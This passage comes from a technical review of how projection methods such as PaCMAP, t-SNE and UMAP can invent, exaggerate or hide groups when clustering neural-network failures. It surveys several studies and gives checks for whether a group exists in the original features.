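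In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) used PaCMAP to prepare a network's activations for clustering. The network was a policy, meaning a network that chooses actions. It had learned by trial and error to solve Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The car often lacks the energy to drive straight up, so it has to climb the left hill first and gain speed on the way down. The policy loses one point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the top, so faster routes score higher.

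Remman and Lekkas started the car from 100 combinations of position and speed and let it drive until it reached the top. At every step they recorded the 64 activations of the second-to-last layer. The car always reached the top, so the failures in this study are slow routes.

Many of the 64 activations were constant or nearly duplicated others, and 13 PCA directions accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance. Remman and Lekkas therefore reduced the data to 13 dimensions, using PaCMAP rather than PCA. To choose the number of neighbours, they drew two-dimensional maps with many values and picked the one that separated the data most clearly while keeping the routes structured.

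Remman and Lekkas then applied TRACLUS, an algorithm for clustering paths. It cuts each path wherever its direction changes sharply and groups the resulting segments with a modified DBSCAN, which compares their positions and angles. The algorithm labeled many segments as noise. They assigned each of these to the group with the closest segments, and repeated this until the groups stopped changing.

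Clustering the 64 activations directly gave 17 groups, and clustering the 13 PaCMAP dimensions gave 42. Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42 after plotting both sets by the car's position and speed. One of the 17 groups seemed to mix at least three behaviours: accelerating right while moving right, braking a rightward movement, and accelerating left while moving left. Remman and Lekkas suggest that PaCMAP arranges the activations in a way that suits TRACLUS, and say the reason needs more investigation.

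Having 42 groups isn't necessarily better than having 17, because smaller groups nearly always look more uniform. Giving every segment its own group would make the groups perfectly uniform, but the division would be useless. PaCMAP is designed to push groups apart, and the neighbour setting was chosen for clear separation, so some of the additional boundaries may come from the method. PaCMAP also changes the distances between segments, which TRACLUS's thresholds depend on. To support the finer division, the study could have checked whether the 42 groups reappeared with other seeds and neighbour settings, or whether they predicted the policy's behaviour from new starting points better than 42 groups made without PaCMAP.

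Some of the 42 groups still seemed to mix behaviours. Remman and Lekkas attribute one of these mixed groups to the policy driving poorly in that region. They may be right, but no result could count against the method if uniform groups are treated as its successes and mixed groups as flaws in the policy.

Remman and Lekkas found weak behaviour where the car has barely enough energy, or not quite enough, to climb the right hill directly. One group there seemed to consist of cars accelerating right for a direct climb, but one car that started in this group soon turned back to the left. They replaced its first action with full acceleration to the left and kept the policy in control after that. The total reward rose from 17 to 22, meaning the car arrived in 78 steps instead of 83.

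A second group seemed to mark a change of direction. One of its cars drove straight up the right hill, but only after a hesitant start. Forcing full acceleration to the right for the first three steps raised the reward from 37 to 41, because the car took four fewer steps.

The simulation has no randomness once the car has started, so neither gain is due to chance. But Remman and Lekkas tested each correction from only one starting point. Applying it to every car that started in the same group would have shown whether the group shares a flaw or just contains one bad route. They acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found the weak behaviour without clustering.

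Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024) used a PaCMAP map without a clustering algorithm in a follow-up on landing a simulated spacecraft, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*. They looked for a failed landing and a successful one that started close together on the map. They then computed engine commands to move the failing craft towards a state with activations like those of the successful one. In one case, this turned a crash with a reward of −115 into a landing with a reward of 241. In the other, the reward for a craft that had hovered without landing rose from −58 to 228. Steering successful craft towards the activations of failed ones made them fail.

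The computation measured distance in the full set of activations, not on the map. The results show that moving the craft to a different state changes what the policy does next, but not that the regions on the map are distinct modes of behaviour, because firing the engine in time to slow a falling craft would help whatever the map looked like.

### Image failures with known causes

The correct groups were not known in advance in either of these studies. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) created failures with known causes to test 99 combinations of features, projection and clustering algorithm. They used six networks for tasks in cars, such as detecting where a driver is looking. They took images that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed, for example by blurring or darkening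 them or by drawing a mask on the driver's face. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause to find. They also mixed in ordinary failures, whose causes they didn't know.

They scored each method in two ways. Purity is the share of a group's images that have the group's most common cause. Coverage is the share of causes that make up at least 90% of some group. Four of the better methods show how these measures relate to the number of groups:

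| Features | Projection | Algorithm | Groups | Causes found, of 29 | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | k-means | 19 | 17 | 93.2% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | k-means | 24 | 20 | 91.0% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 174 | 28 | 94.3% |
| ResNet-50 | None | HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 | 93.8% |

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are general image classifiers, so these features describe the images and not the internal state of the failing network. Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, a combination that found 28 of the 29 causes. But it produced about six groups for every cause it found, so counting groups would greatly overestimate the number of kinds of failure. For the network that detects head position, it produced 77 groups for eight causes. The researchers had altered images of nine head positions, which gives 72 pairs of cause and position, so many of the groups may represent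 one cause in one position.

The number of groups also makes the comparison with k-means unfair. For each network, k-means was limited to between 5 and 35 groups, so it could not have produced 77. Smaller groups are more likely to be at least 90% pure, which raises coverage. A fairer test would have let k-means make as many groups as DBSCAN.

With features from general image classifiers, the median coverage was 85% for methods that used UMAP and 55% for those that used PCA or no projection. This is better evidence for UMAP than a silhouette score could be, because the researchers knew the causes independently of any projection. But they reduced the data to two dimensions with UMAP and to ten with PCA, and they chose ten by running k-means on the head-position images. Some of the difference could come from these settings.

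Attaoui and colleagues also compared clusterings of the head-position failures in the original features and in two UMAP dimensions. The average silhouette scores were similar, which they took as evidence that two dimensions were enough. But two clusterings can have the same score and still group the failures differently. Checking how many pairs of failures were in the same cluster in both would have been more informative.

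Rare causes were harder to find. The researchers varied how often each cause occurred and called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures. The recommended method found every frequent cause but only 85% of the infrequent ones. With k-means in place of DBSCAN, it found 87% of the frequent causes and 46% of the infrequent ones. No method did well on causes of less than 5% of the failures, which would be fewer than 20 cases in a set of 400.

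The choice of features also affected purity. On the altered images, features from general image classifiers gave a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for features from autoencoders or from heatmaps of what had influenced the failing network's output. This is partly because blur and darkness affect the whole image, while the heatmaps show which parts of it influenced the output. On ordinary failures of three of the networks, heatmaps of an internal layer of the failing network gave the highest purity, 92%, compared with 87% for the recommended method. The causes of these failures were only presumed, from settings in the software that generated the images. Even so, the result suggests that features that work well on altered images may not be the best for ordinary failures.

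### Silhouettes of 0.8 and 0.1

A later study reports a much larger advantage for UMAP. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared ways of choosing which inputs to test a network on. They wanted to count the distinct faults that each choice exposed, so they grouped the wrong answers and treated each group as one fault. To find a good grouping method, they ran DBSCAN after three kinds of projection:

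| Projection | Silhouette, malware detection | Silhouette, film reviews | DBCV, malware detection | DBCV, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| PCA | 0.06 | 0.25 | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.01 |

The random projection multiplies the features by random weights. Zhang and colleagues used these scores to choose UMAP with DBSCAN for both datasets.

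Their account of the experiment doesn't specify which distances were used to compute the scores. They were probably distances in the reduced data, since DBSCAN worked on the reduced data and the study's illustrations of the groups show reduced features. If so, each projection supplied both the groups and the distances used to judge them. UMAP pulls neighbours together, which lowers a, and pushes other cases away, which raises b, so it increases the silhouette whether or not the groups are well separated in the original features. PCA and random projections do neither, and they scored about the same even though PCA keeps as much variation as possible.

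DBCV would have the same problem, because it would use the same reduced data. A fairer comparison would compute the silhouettes of each method's groups from the original features. The scores would probably all be low, but they would at least measure the same thing. The study also reports PCA scores only with DBSCAN, so it doesn't show how PCA would have scored with k-means or HDBSCAN.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on distances. They picked three groups at random from each of four datasets and retrained a network on 85% of one group's errors. They then measured the gain in accuracy on the rest of that group and on the other groups.

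| Dataset | Gain on the same group | Gain on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering angles | 87% | 19% |
| Malware detection | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

They conclude that each group represents a unique fault. The results do show that the groups are related to how the networks fail, which no silhouette score could establish. But retraining on any set of similar cases should help most with other cases like them, even if the set is an arbitrary slice of a larger group. The film review network only classifies reviews as positive or negative, so a group might consist mostly of positive reviews that it classified as negative. Retraining on these could simply make it output "positive" more often. The researchers retrained only on groups from the UMAP methods, so the test also can't show whether groups from PCA would have done worse.

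## How a projection invents, exaggerates or hides groups

UMAP's silhouettes of 0.8 and 0.9 in the previous section may reflect UMAP more than the data. A projection can exaggerate small differences and put cases in the wrong place. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2017) compares misplaced cases to the errors in flat maps of the Earth. Pressing the whole globe flat puts Washington next to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, which is a false neighbourhood. The Mercator map cuts the globe open and puts Alaska far from Russia, which is a tear. On a map of failures, false neighbourhoods can merge different kinds of failure, and tears can split one kind into several.

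### The same map from strong and weak groups

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE map doesn't show how well separated its groups are in the original features. For any dataset divided into groups, t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from another dataset whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the first one's.

An example with 400 failures in two groups of 200 shows why. Two failures are a distance of 1 apart if they belong to the same group and 2 apart if they don't, so every failure has a silhouette of (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5.

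Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances √101, or 10.05, within a group and √104, or 10.20, between groups. The silhouette falls to 0.15/10.20, or 0.015, because failures in different groups are now only 1.5% further apart than failures in the same group.

t-SNE can't detect the change. It uses the original features only to compute the probabilities p(j|i), and each term in that formula becomes

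exp(−(d² + 100) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−100 / 2σ²)

The last factor is the same for all of a case's neighbours, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the width σ that gives the chosen perplexity. t-SNE therefore minimises the same loss for both datasets.

Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't affect t-SNE either, because σ grows or shrinks to match. Bergam and colleagues can therefore bring a dataset's silhouette as close to zero as they like, without changing its map, by shrinking the dataset and then adding a constant. They also give a two-group example whose map has a perfect silhouette of 1, whatever the silhouette of the original data.

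Real features can come close to this situation. If each case had its own feature, equal to √50 for that case and zero for all others, every squared distance would grow by exactly 100. Unrelated variation has a similar effect. In the earlier example with 4,096 activations, it adds about 8,192 to the squared distance between any two answers. But this amount varies by about 181 from pair to pair, while the difference between right and wrong answers adds only 16. The constant part of the noise doesn't affect t-SNE, but the variation would still make the groups in that example hard to see.

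Ignoring an added constant can help t-SNE find groups despite some kinds of noise. Bergam and colleagues sampled two groups from bell-shaped distributions in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the original distances became more alike, but the maps hardly changed. The two groups in the example above are also still real after the addition, because each failure's nearest neighbours are still in its own group. However, the map doesn't show that the difference between the groups has become tiny.

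Bergam and colleagues did the same with measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They built an impostor dataset with much weaker groups but with distances in the same rank order, and its t-SNE map was hard to distinguish from the original's. UMAP also showed much the same groups for both datasets, though it moved some of them. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before computing its weights, which removes most, but not all, of an added constant.

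Running PCA first makes t-SNE's maps depend slightly on the constant. In tests on 1,000 points, Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

### What PaCMAP would do with the same data

These theorems don't cover PaCMAP, so the following argument is based on its design rather than on a published result. It uses the two datasets from the example, before and after the addition of 100, with PaCMAP's optional PCA step turned off.

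PaCMAP picks neighbours by squared distance, scaled by how spread out the cases are locally. In the example, that spread is the same for every case, so all ten of a failure's neighbours come from its own group in both datasets. For each mid-near pair, PaCMAP picks the second closest of six random cases, and the addition doesn't change their order. About 89% of these pairs stay inside a group in both datasets. PaCMAP chooses the further pairs at random, so with the same seed and the same way of breaking ties, all three lists of pairs would be identical for the two datasets.

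Identical lists give the same loss, so only the starting positions would differ. The PCA map puts the two groups about 1.7 apart before the addition and 1.9 after it, while the spread within each group along the second axis grows from about 0.04 to 0.36. Because the groups start apart both times and the same forces then act on them, PaCMAP should draw groups with a silhouette of 0.015 about as clearly as groups with a silhouette of 0.5.

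PaCMAP can be more sensitive to the constant when some regions are denser than others. In the earlier example of a failure in a sparse region, PaCMAP selected a neighbour in an equally sparse region over a slightly closer one in a dense region. If the sparse-region candidate is 5 away and the dense-region candidate is 4 away, their scaled distances are 1.6 and 4, so PaCMAP still selects the sparse-region candidate. After adding 100 to every squared distance, the scaled distances are about 1.078 and 1.072, and it selects the dense-region candidate instead. The constant has nearly cancelled the correction for density, so a loose group could become attached to a dense one.

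The default PCA step could also make the groups in the example harder to tell apart. Before the addition, the groups would remain far apart in the 100 dimensions that PCA keeps. After it, PCA would still keep the direction that separates the groups, but the other 99 would be arbitrary picks from hundreds of directions with equal variance. If those picks were random, squared distances would average about 25 within a group and 28.5 between groups, and both would vary by about 3 from pair to pair. Some failures would then have neighbours from the wrong group.

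A trivial shared trait could produce a convincing group in the same way. Suppose each failure has 30 active SAE units, all with the value 1. Twenty of the failures share one unit for a formatting mark, and no other units are shared. Any two of those 20 are 7.62 apart, and all other pairs are 7.75 apart. With the PCA step off, each of the 20 would have all ten of its neighbours among the other 19, so PaCMAP would probably draw them as a separate clump, even though their silhouette in the original features would be only 0.017.

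Some experimental evidence suggests that clustering projected data can give too many groups. In *Haematology dimension reduction, a large scale application to regular care haematology data*, Joosse, Chumsaeng-Reijers and colleagues (2025) clustered blood tests with more than 70 measurements each, using HDBSCAN and k-means before and after reducing the data with PaCMAP and other methods. They report that clustering the reduced data overestimated the number of groups. Similarly, in the Mountain Car study, using PaCMAP raised the number of groups from 17 to 42.

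Joosse and colleagues treated the groups found in the original data as correct. But nobody knows the true number of groups, and HDBSCAN can miss real ones in data with many dimensions, so some of the extra groups in the projection may be real.

### Nearly identical data, very different maps

Adding a constant can also make two very different datasets almost the same. If you shrink any dataset and then add 1 to every squared distance, all the squared distances end up close to 1, but the possible t-SNE maps don't change. If you do this to a dataset with five groups and to one with none, their distances become nearly indistinguishable, yet t-SNE can still show five groups in the first and none in the second.

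Bergam and colleagues' second theorem generalizes this. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by as small a percentage as you like. To demonstrate this, they took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by 1% or less. Different changes gave very different maps. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

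These changes were designed to produce particular pictures, and random noise would rarely do the same. With PaCMAP, random irregularities among nearly equidistant failures should link cases from all over the dataset, giving one cloud rather than several groups. The danger comes from small features that many cases share, such as a prompt template or a final token, because they can determine most of the neighbour lists when all distances are nearly equal.

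### One added case

A single point can also hide real groups. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA map hardly changed.

In a high-dimensional dataset, points are usually closer to the mean than to each other. If each of the 2,000 features has a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same group are typically about √4,000, or 63, apart, but every point is only about √2,000, or 45, from the mean. A point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. At a perplexity of 30, it would receive roughly half of each point's total affinity, with the rest spread over hundreds of points in both groups. Keeping every point near the added one would then reduce the projection's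 loss more than keeping the groups apart.

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can fail to distinguish grouped data from ungrouped data at a perplexity of 1, where all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. They constructed one dataset with no groups and another with two groups and a silhouette of 0.42. After they added a central point to each dataset, the set of maps t-SNE could produce was the same for both.

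With 1,000 points in two groups, one central point distorted the UMAP map less than the t-SNE map, though several could still change the shapes of the groups significantly. PaCMAP should also be less vulnerable to a single central point, because that point can take up only one of a case's ten neighbour pairs, and all ten count equally. Several central points could still take up most of those pairs.

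A case in a table of failures can be central by accident. Two cases that each have 30 active SAE units and share none are 7.7 apart, but an empty answer with no active units is only 5.5 from each. Filling in missing values with averages also moves a case towards the centre.

### Outliers that the map pulls in

Bergam and colleagues tested the effect of adding points to RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, which fall into five topics. Adding 220 points near the centre of the data could halve the topics' silhouette score on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topics intact, but t-SNE drew the outliers as if they were part of the groups.

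Another theorem from Bergam and colleagues limits how far out t-SNE can place a point. On a t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest can't be much more than 3.3 times the greatest distance between any two of the others, however extreme the outlier is in the original features. In practice, they seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 times that distance.

In t-SNE, each case's probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is extremely far away, so an outlier always has a minimum affinity to the other cases. If its point on the map were very far from the rest, its affinity there would be below that minimum, and t-SNE would pull it closer until the two affinities matched.

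A projection could hide a rare and serious failure by mixing it with ordinary cases. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP was no better than t-SNE at showing distant outliers, and tended to place them deep inside groups, whereas t-SNE left them at the edges.

PaCMAP probably pulls outliers towards the main groups too, because an outlier's neighbour and mid-near pairs pull equally hard no matter how far away it is in the original features. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) provides some evidence for this. On a collection of X-ray images, UMAP showed small groups of unusual images beside the main groups, but these were largely missing from the PaCMAP and TriMap maps. So UMAP can show small groups of outliers that resemble each other,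 even though it hides isolated ones.

### Groups torn apart

Nonlinear projections often split continuous data into separate groups. In *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that t-SNE and UMAP broke the mammoth skeleton into pieces, while PaCMAP kept its overall shape. They also mapped 59,286 blood cells from people with HIV. UMAP put two related types of dendritic cell far apart, but t-SNE, TriMap and PaCMAP put them close together. Both results favour PaCMAP, though several of the researchers had developed it.

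t-SNE can tear compact groups as well. On the MNIST map by Wang and colleagues, it split two of the ten digits into two separate pieces each, which none of the other methods did.

A group can appear split because of a problem that arises before the projection places any points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a UMAP map of fibre tracts on which one large class appeared as several clumps, because the list of neighbours contained too few links between members of the class. Two runs with the same default settings also gave different layouts. Moving the points for longer wouldn't fix such a split, because UMAP has too few links to pull the clumps together.

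### Groups merged or flattened

PaCMAP can also merge groups that are separate in the data. *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs*, the paper that introduced LocalMAP, shows a PaCMAP map of MNIST on which six digits form two large groups of three. Projecting each large group on its own separated its three digits.

They give a theorem to explain this. If the chance that a case in one group lists a case in another as a neighbour stays fixed as the dataset grows, the ratio of neighbour pairs to further pairs between the two groups rises in proportion to the total number of cases. For two groups of 100 failures on a map of 400 cases, about 1,000 further pairs push the groups apart. If the analyst adds 3,600 successes that resemble neither group, the number of false neighbour pairs between the groups stays the same, but only about 100 further pairs push the groups apart. Adding successes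 can therefore merge two kinds of failure that were separate on a map of failures alone.

Redrawing the map with other seeds may not reveal that it has merged separate groups, because the merged group can look the same every time. In the LocalMAP experiments, no run of PaCMAP or the other rival methods clearly separated all ten digits.

Noise can also cause mergers. *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026) compared methods on simple curved shapes. PaCMAP kept the S-shaped sheet in one piece when there was no noise, while t-SNE and UMAP broke it up. With noise, PaCMAP tended to keep false connections that TriMap suppressed. PaCMAP pulls neighbours and mid-near pairs together, which protects against tearing but may also make it slow to break false connections.

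A map can show the correct groups and still hide structure inside them. *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts by Evaluating the Model in the High-dimensional Data* (2025) tested t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP on five round groups in four dimensions, and all three methods showed five groups. The study then fitted a surface to each map and traced it through the original four dimensions. For PaCMAP, the surface was nearly flat inside every group, although the groups extended in all four directions. The study found no explanation for this. If two subkinds of failure differed mainly in a direction that the surface left out, they would overlap on the map.

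### Evidence that the groups are often real

Bergam and colleagues report that Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that t-SNE shows separate groups on the map if the groups in the original data are round and far enough apart. An analyst reading a map needs a proof of the reverse, that separate groups on the map come from clear groups in the data. The example with squared distances of 101 and 104 shows that no such proof is possible for t-SNE.

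Real data often don't meet the conditions either. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who found real datasets whose known groups t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. The groups in those datasets were less separated than the proof by Arora and colleagues requires. A map without groups is therefore weak evidence that all the failures are of one kind.

Biologists have debated the same problem in the t-SNE and UMAP maps they use to look for cell types, which are made from the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that these maps are so distorted that they do more harm than good in exploring data. On average, fewer than half of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map were also among its 30 nearest in the original data.

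Maps can also misrepresent which cells are mixed together. One dataset combined mouse embryo cells grown inside and outside the uterus. The two sources were well mixed in the original features but looked more separate on the map. When the same data were scaled differently, some populations were completely unmixed in the original features but looked well mixed on the map. A map of failures and successes could mislead in both ways, so its colours can't establish that a group contains only failures.

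Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant preserved both about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP maps did. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these results but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Lause and colleagues instead checked whether a cell's neighbours on the map were of the same type as the cell. A classifier based on those neighbours was right more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for the elephant and for PCA. All the maps kept fewer than 40% of the ten nearest neighbours, but the replacements on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were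 usually cells of the same type.

In *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, Herring and Lister (2025) also responded to Chari and Pachter, questioning the use of nearest neighbours as a test.

The cell types in the real datasets came from earlier clustering, which could favour methods that produce similar clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types. t-SNE and UMAP separated the types, while PCA and the elephant didn't. This is good evidence that t-SNE and UMAP can find real groups, but it doesn't test whether they invent groups, because the simulated data had real ones.

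Lause and colleagues also found that the silhouettes of the cell types were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are unreliable and may not be worth preserving. That could be true, but Bergam and colleagues' theorem shows that t-SNE can also raise the silhouette of groups that differ very little, so the increase alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

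The two sides disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances, advise against using them for further measurements, and want researchers to confirm any finding in the high-dimensional data. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, whereas Chari and Pachter prefer to start with analyses aimed at a specific question. Someone with several hundred unexplained failures may not have a specific question yet. That is a good reason to draw a map, provided each group on it must then pass a test in the original features.

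### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps on the map, but cases in different groups look much alike | The projection has exaggerated a small difference | Compute the silhouette of the same groups in the original features |
| A group appears with only some seeds or settings | Random pairs or the starting position created it | Redraw the map many times and count how often the same cases stay together |
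| Two clumps contain the same sort of failure | The projection has torn one group | Count the nearest-neighbour links between the clumps in the original features |
| One clump contains several sorts of failure | The projection has merged groups | Project the clump alone, then test any new groups in the original features |
| No groups at all | Central cases or noise may be hiding them | Find cases that are on unusually many neighbour lists, and redraw the map without them |
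| No outliers at all | The projection has pulled them in | List the cases with the greatest distance to their nearest neighbour in the original features |
| A group seems to contain only failures | The map has separated the failures from similar successes | Count the successes among each failure's nearest neighbours in the original features |

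## Testing whether a group exists in the original features

Suppose a map of 400 failures shows a separate clump of 40. The clump could be a real group or an artefact. The checks below start with the quickest and end with the strongest. Redrawing the map a few times takes minutes, while a full test on null data can take an hour or more.

### Redrawing the map

The analyst redraws the map with other seeds, other numbers of neighbours and random subsamples of the cases, then applies the same clustering algorithm each time. Group 3 in one run may be group 7 in the next, so the comparison has to use pairs of cases. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, trace to Hubert and Arabie (1985):

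ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a group in both runs. Of the N pairs in total, A share a group in the first run and B share one in the second. E = AB/N is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (A + B)/2. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

For example, two runs might each divide 12 failures into two groups of six, with one failure from each group swapping places between runs. Each run puts 30 of the 66 pairs of failures in the same group, and 20 pairs are together in both runs. The number expected by chance is 30 × 30/66, or 13.6, so the ARI is (20 − 13.6)/(30 − 13.6), or 0.39.

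The ARI can stay high even when a rare group is lost. Suppose one run finds groups of 194, 194 and 12 failures, and the next splits the 12 evenly between the two large groups. The ARI is still 0.94. Computing the share of each group's pairs that stay together makes the loss visible. For the group of 12, that share is 30 of 66, or 45%.

A random subsample of 80% of the cases would contain about ten of those 12 failures. Each failure would then have only about nine others in its group, fewer than PaCMAP's default of ten neighbours. Lowering the number of neighbours to eight keeps the comparison fair. Sampling with replacement, as in a bootstrap, duplicates some cases, and the duplicates can form tiny groups.

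Average quality scores don't reveal instability. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compared t-SNE and UMAP maps across bootstrap samples. The two methods had similar average trustworthiness, a score that falls when cases that were not neighbours in the data become neighbours on the map. But distances on the UMAP maps varied much more from sample to sample than distances on the t-SNE maps.

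Even PCA can produce different axes from different samples of the same data. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, ran it on 40 random subsets of 5,000 MNIST digits. In ten of them, the second axis turned by more than 60 degrees because the second and third directions explain almost the same amount of variance. A set of 400 failures can have the same problem. PaCMAP normally starts from the PCA map, so its arrangement of groups may change too.

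Groups that keep reappearing when the map is redrawn can still be artefacts. Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE and UMAP can draw much the same groups even when those groups have almost vanished from the data.

### Counting the neighbours that the map kept

The next check compares each case's nearest neighbours in the original features with its nearest neighbours on the map. Some overlap occurs by chance, so Han corrects for it. If a map of n cases keeps a share s of a case's k nearest neighbours, the corrected score is

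((n − 1)s − k) / (n − 1 − k)

A random map scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. With 400 failures and k = 10, a case that keeps four of its ten neighbours scores 0.38.

Low scores are normal for PaCMAP. On maps of 7,180 tissue images, the average tumour image kept 3.7 of its ten nearest neighbours with PaCMAP, 4.1 with UMAP, 6.0 with t-SNE and 0.4 with PCA. On twelve datasets with at least 50,000 cases each, PaCMAP's corrected scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.298, and t-SNE's were always at least twice as high. A low score doesn't rule out a group, because a case's neighbours on the map may belong to the same group as its neighbours in the original features.

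For studying failures, a more useful version sets k according to the size of the suspected group. For the clump of 40, the analyst would compare each member's 39 nearest neighbours. Han tested this idea on 33 subtypes of nerve cell, measuring how many of the cells nearest a subtype's centre were no longer nearest to it on the map. The size-matched score predicted these losses better than the score for ten neighbours, with a rank correlation of −0.93 compared with −0.51.

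### The 2026 test of local and global fidelity

Han also developed a test for choosing between two maps. The local score uses each case's ten nearest neighbours. The global score averages the same corrected overlap over neighbourhoods of 30% to 50% of the data, so it depends on which half of the cases is nearer and which is farther. The test declares one map local and the other global only if the first has a significantly higher local score and the second a significantly higher global score. Its p-value is the larger of the two. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)

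On a million text passages, t-SNE led PCA by 0.213 on the local score, and PCA led t-SNE by 0.062 on the global score, with a p-value of 0.000026. When Han compared t-SNE with PaCMAP, the test classified t-SNE as local and PaCMAP as global on seven of the twelve large datasets. On the other five, t-SNE scored higher on both. Whether PaCMAP preserves the overall arrangement better than t-SNE, as its reputation suggests, therefore depends on the data.

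The scores of neighbouring cases are not independent, because a map that tears one region lowers the score of every case in it. Han therefore divides the data into 20 blocks with k-means, recalculates the difference between the maps with each block left out in turn, and uses the spread of the 20 results to calculate the standard error.

To measure the error rates, Han shifted the scores so that the two maps had equal averages and counted how often the test still found a difference at the 5% level. Over 48 comparisons with PCA, the global test did so 4.6% of the time on average. In a separate experiment with 50 random subsamples of each dataset, the local test wrongly found a difference at most 2.0% of the time, and the global test never did. Tests that treated cases as independent were wrong up to 20% of the time on the local score and up to 48% on the global score. The block method can be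 less dependable when PaCMAP or a variant of PCA is the global map. Its error rate in those comparisons averaged 5.2% but ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%.

These error rates matter for maps of failures because failures from the same prompt template will often be neighbours and have similar scores. But the test only compares how faithful two finished maps are at each scale. It doesn't test whether the groups on either map exist, so a map can do better than the other on both scores and still show a false group.

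### Separating errors in the neighbour graph from errors in drawing it

If a group falls into two pieces on a UMAP map, either UMAP failed to link the pieces or it linked them and then drew them apart. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* offers two measures, precision and recall, for telling which happened. They use only the neighbour graph (the weighted links that UMAP builds before it places any points) and a label for the group each case should belong to.

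Precision is the share of a case's total link weight that goes to cases with the same label. Low precision means that the graph itself pulls different groups together. The simplest version of recall is

T / (T + U)

where T is the number of same-label cases linked directly to the case, and U is the number it can't reach at all by following links between cases with that label. Suppose five failures share a label. Failure a has links to b and c, while d and e are linked only to each other. The recall of a is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. A new link from a to d raises it to 3/3, or 1, because a can now reach e through d. A stricter version counts every missing direct link in U and would give 3/4.

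The paper applies these measures to 19,029 fibre tracts from the brain, each with 40 features and one of eight labels. On one UMAP map, another class split a small class in two. The small class had very high recall, so links connected all its members and the split must have come from the drawing stage. A second run with the same settings drew the class in one piece. Some of its members had lower precision because they also had links to the class that split it, so the two classes were close in the original features.

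The large class described earlier, which appeared as several clumps because it had too few links, had a recall near zero. The researchers looked for a t-SNE perplexity that would connect this class and settled on 1,331; the usual default is 30. At much higher values, other classes began to merge.

You can't make this distinction with an ordinary quality score. The small class had a higher silhouette score on the map from the run where it appeared in one piece, but that only shows that the class was more compact and better separated on that map.

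The paper tests the method on t-SNE and UMAP. An analyst could compute the same measures from PaCMAP's neighbour pairs, giving every link equal weight. High recall would still suggest that a split came from the projection, but low recall would be harder to interpret, because PaCMAP's mid-near pairs can also keep a group's points together.

The need for labels is a bigger obstacle, since unexplained failures have none. Labels taken from the map don't solve this, because PaCMAP and UMAP draw the map from the same links, so precision would be high almost automatically.

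### Measuring separation in the original features

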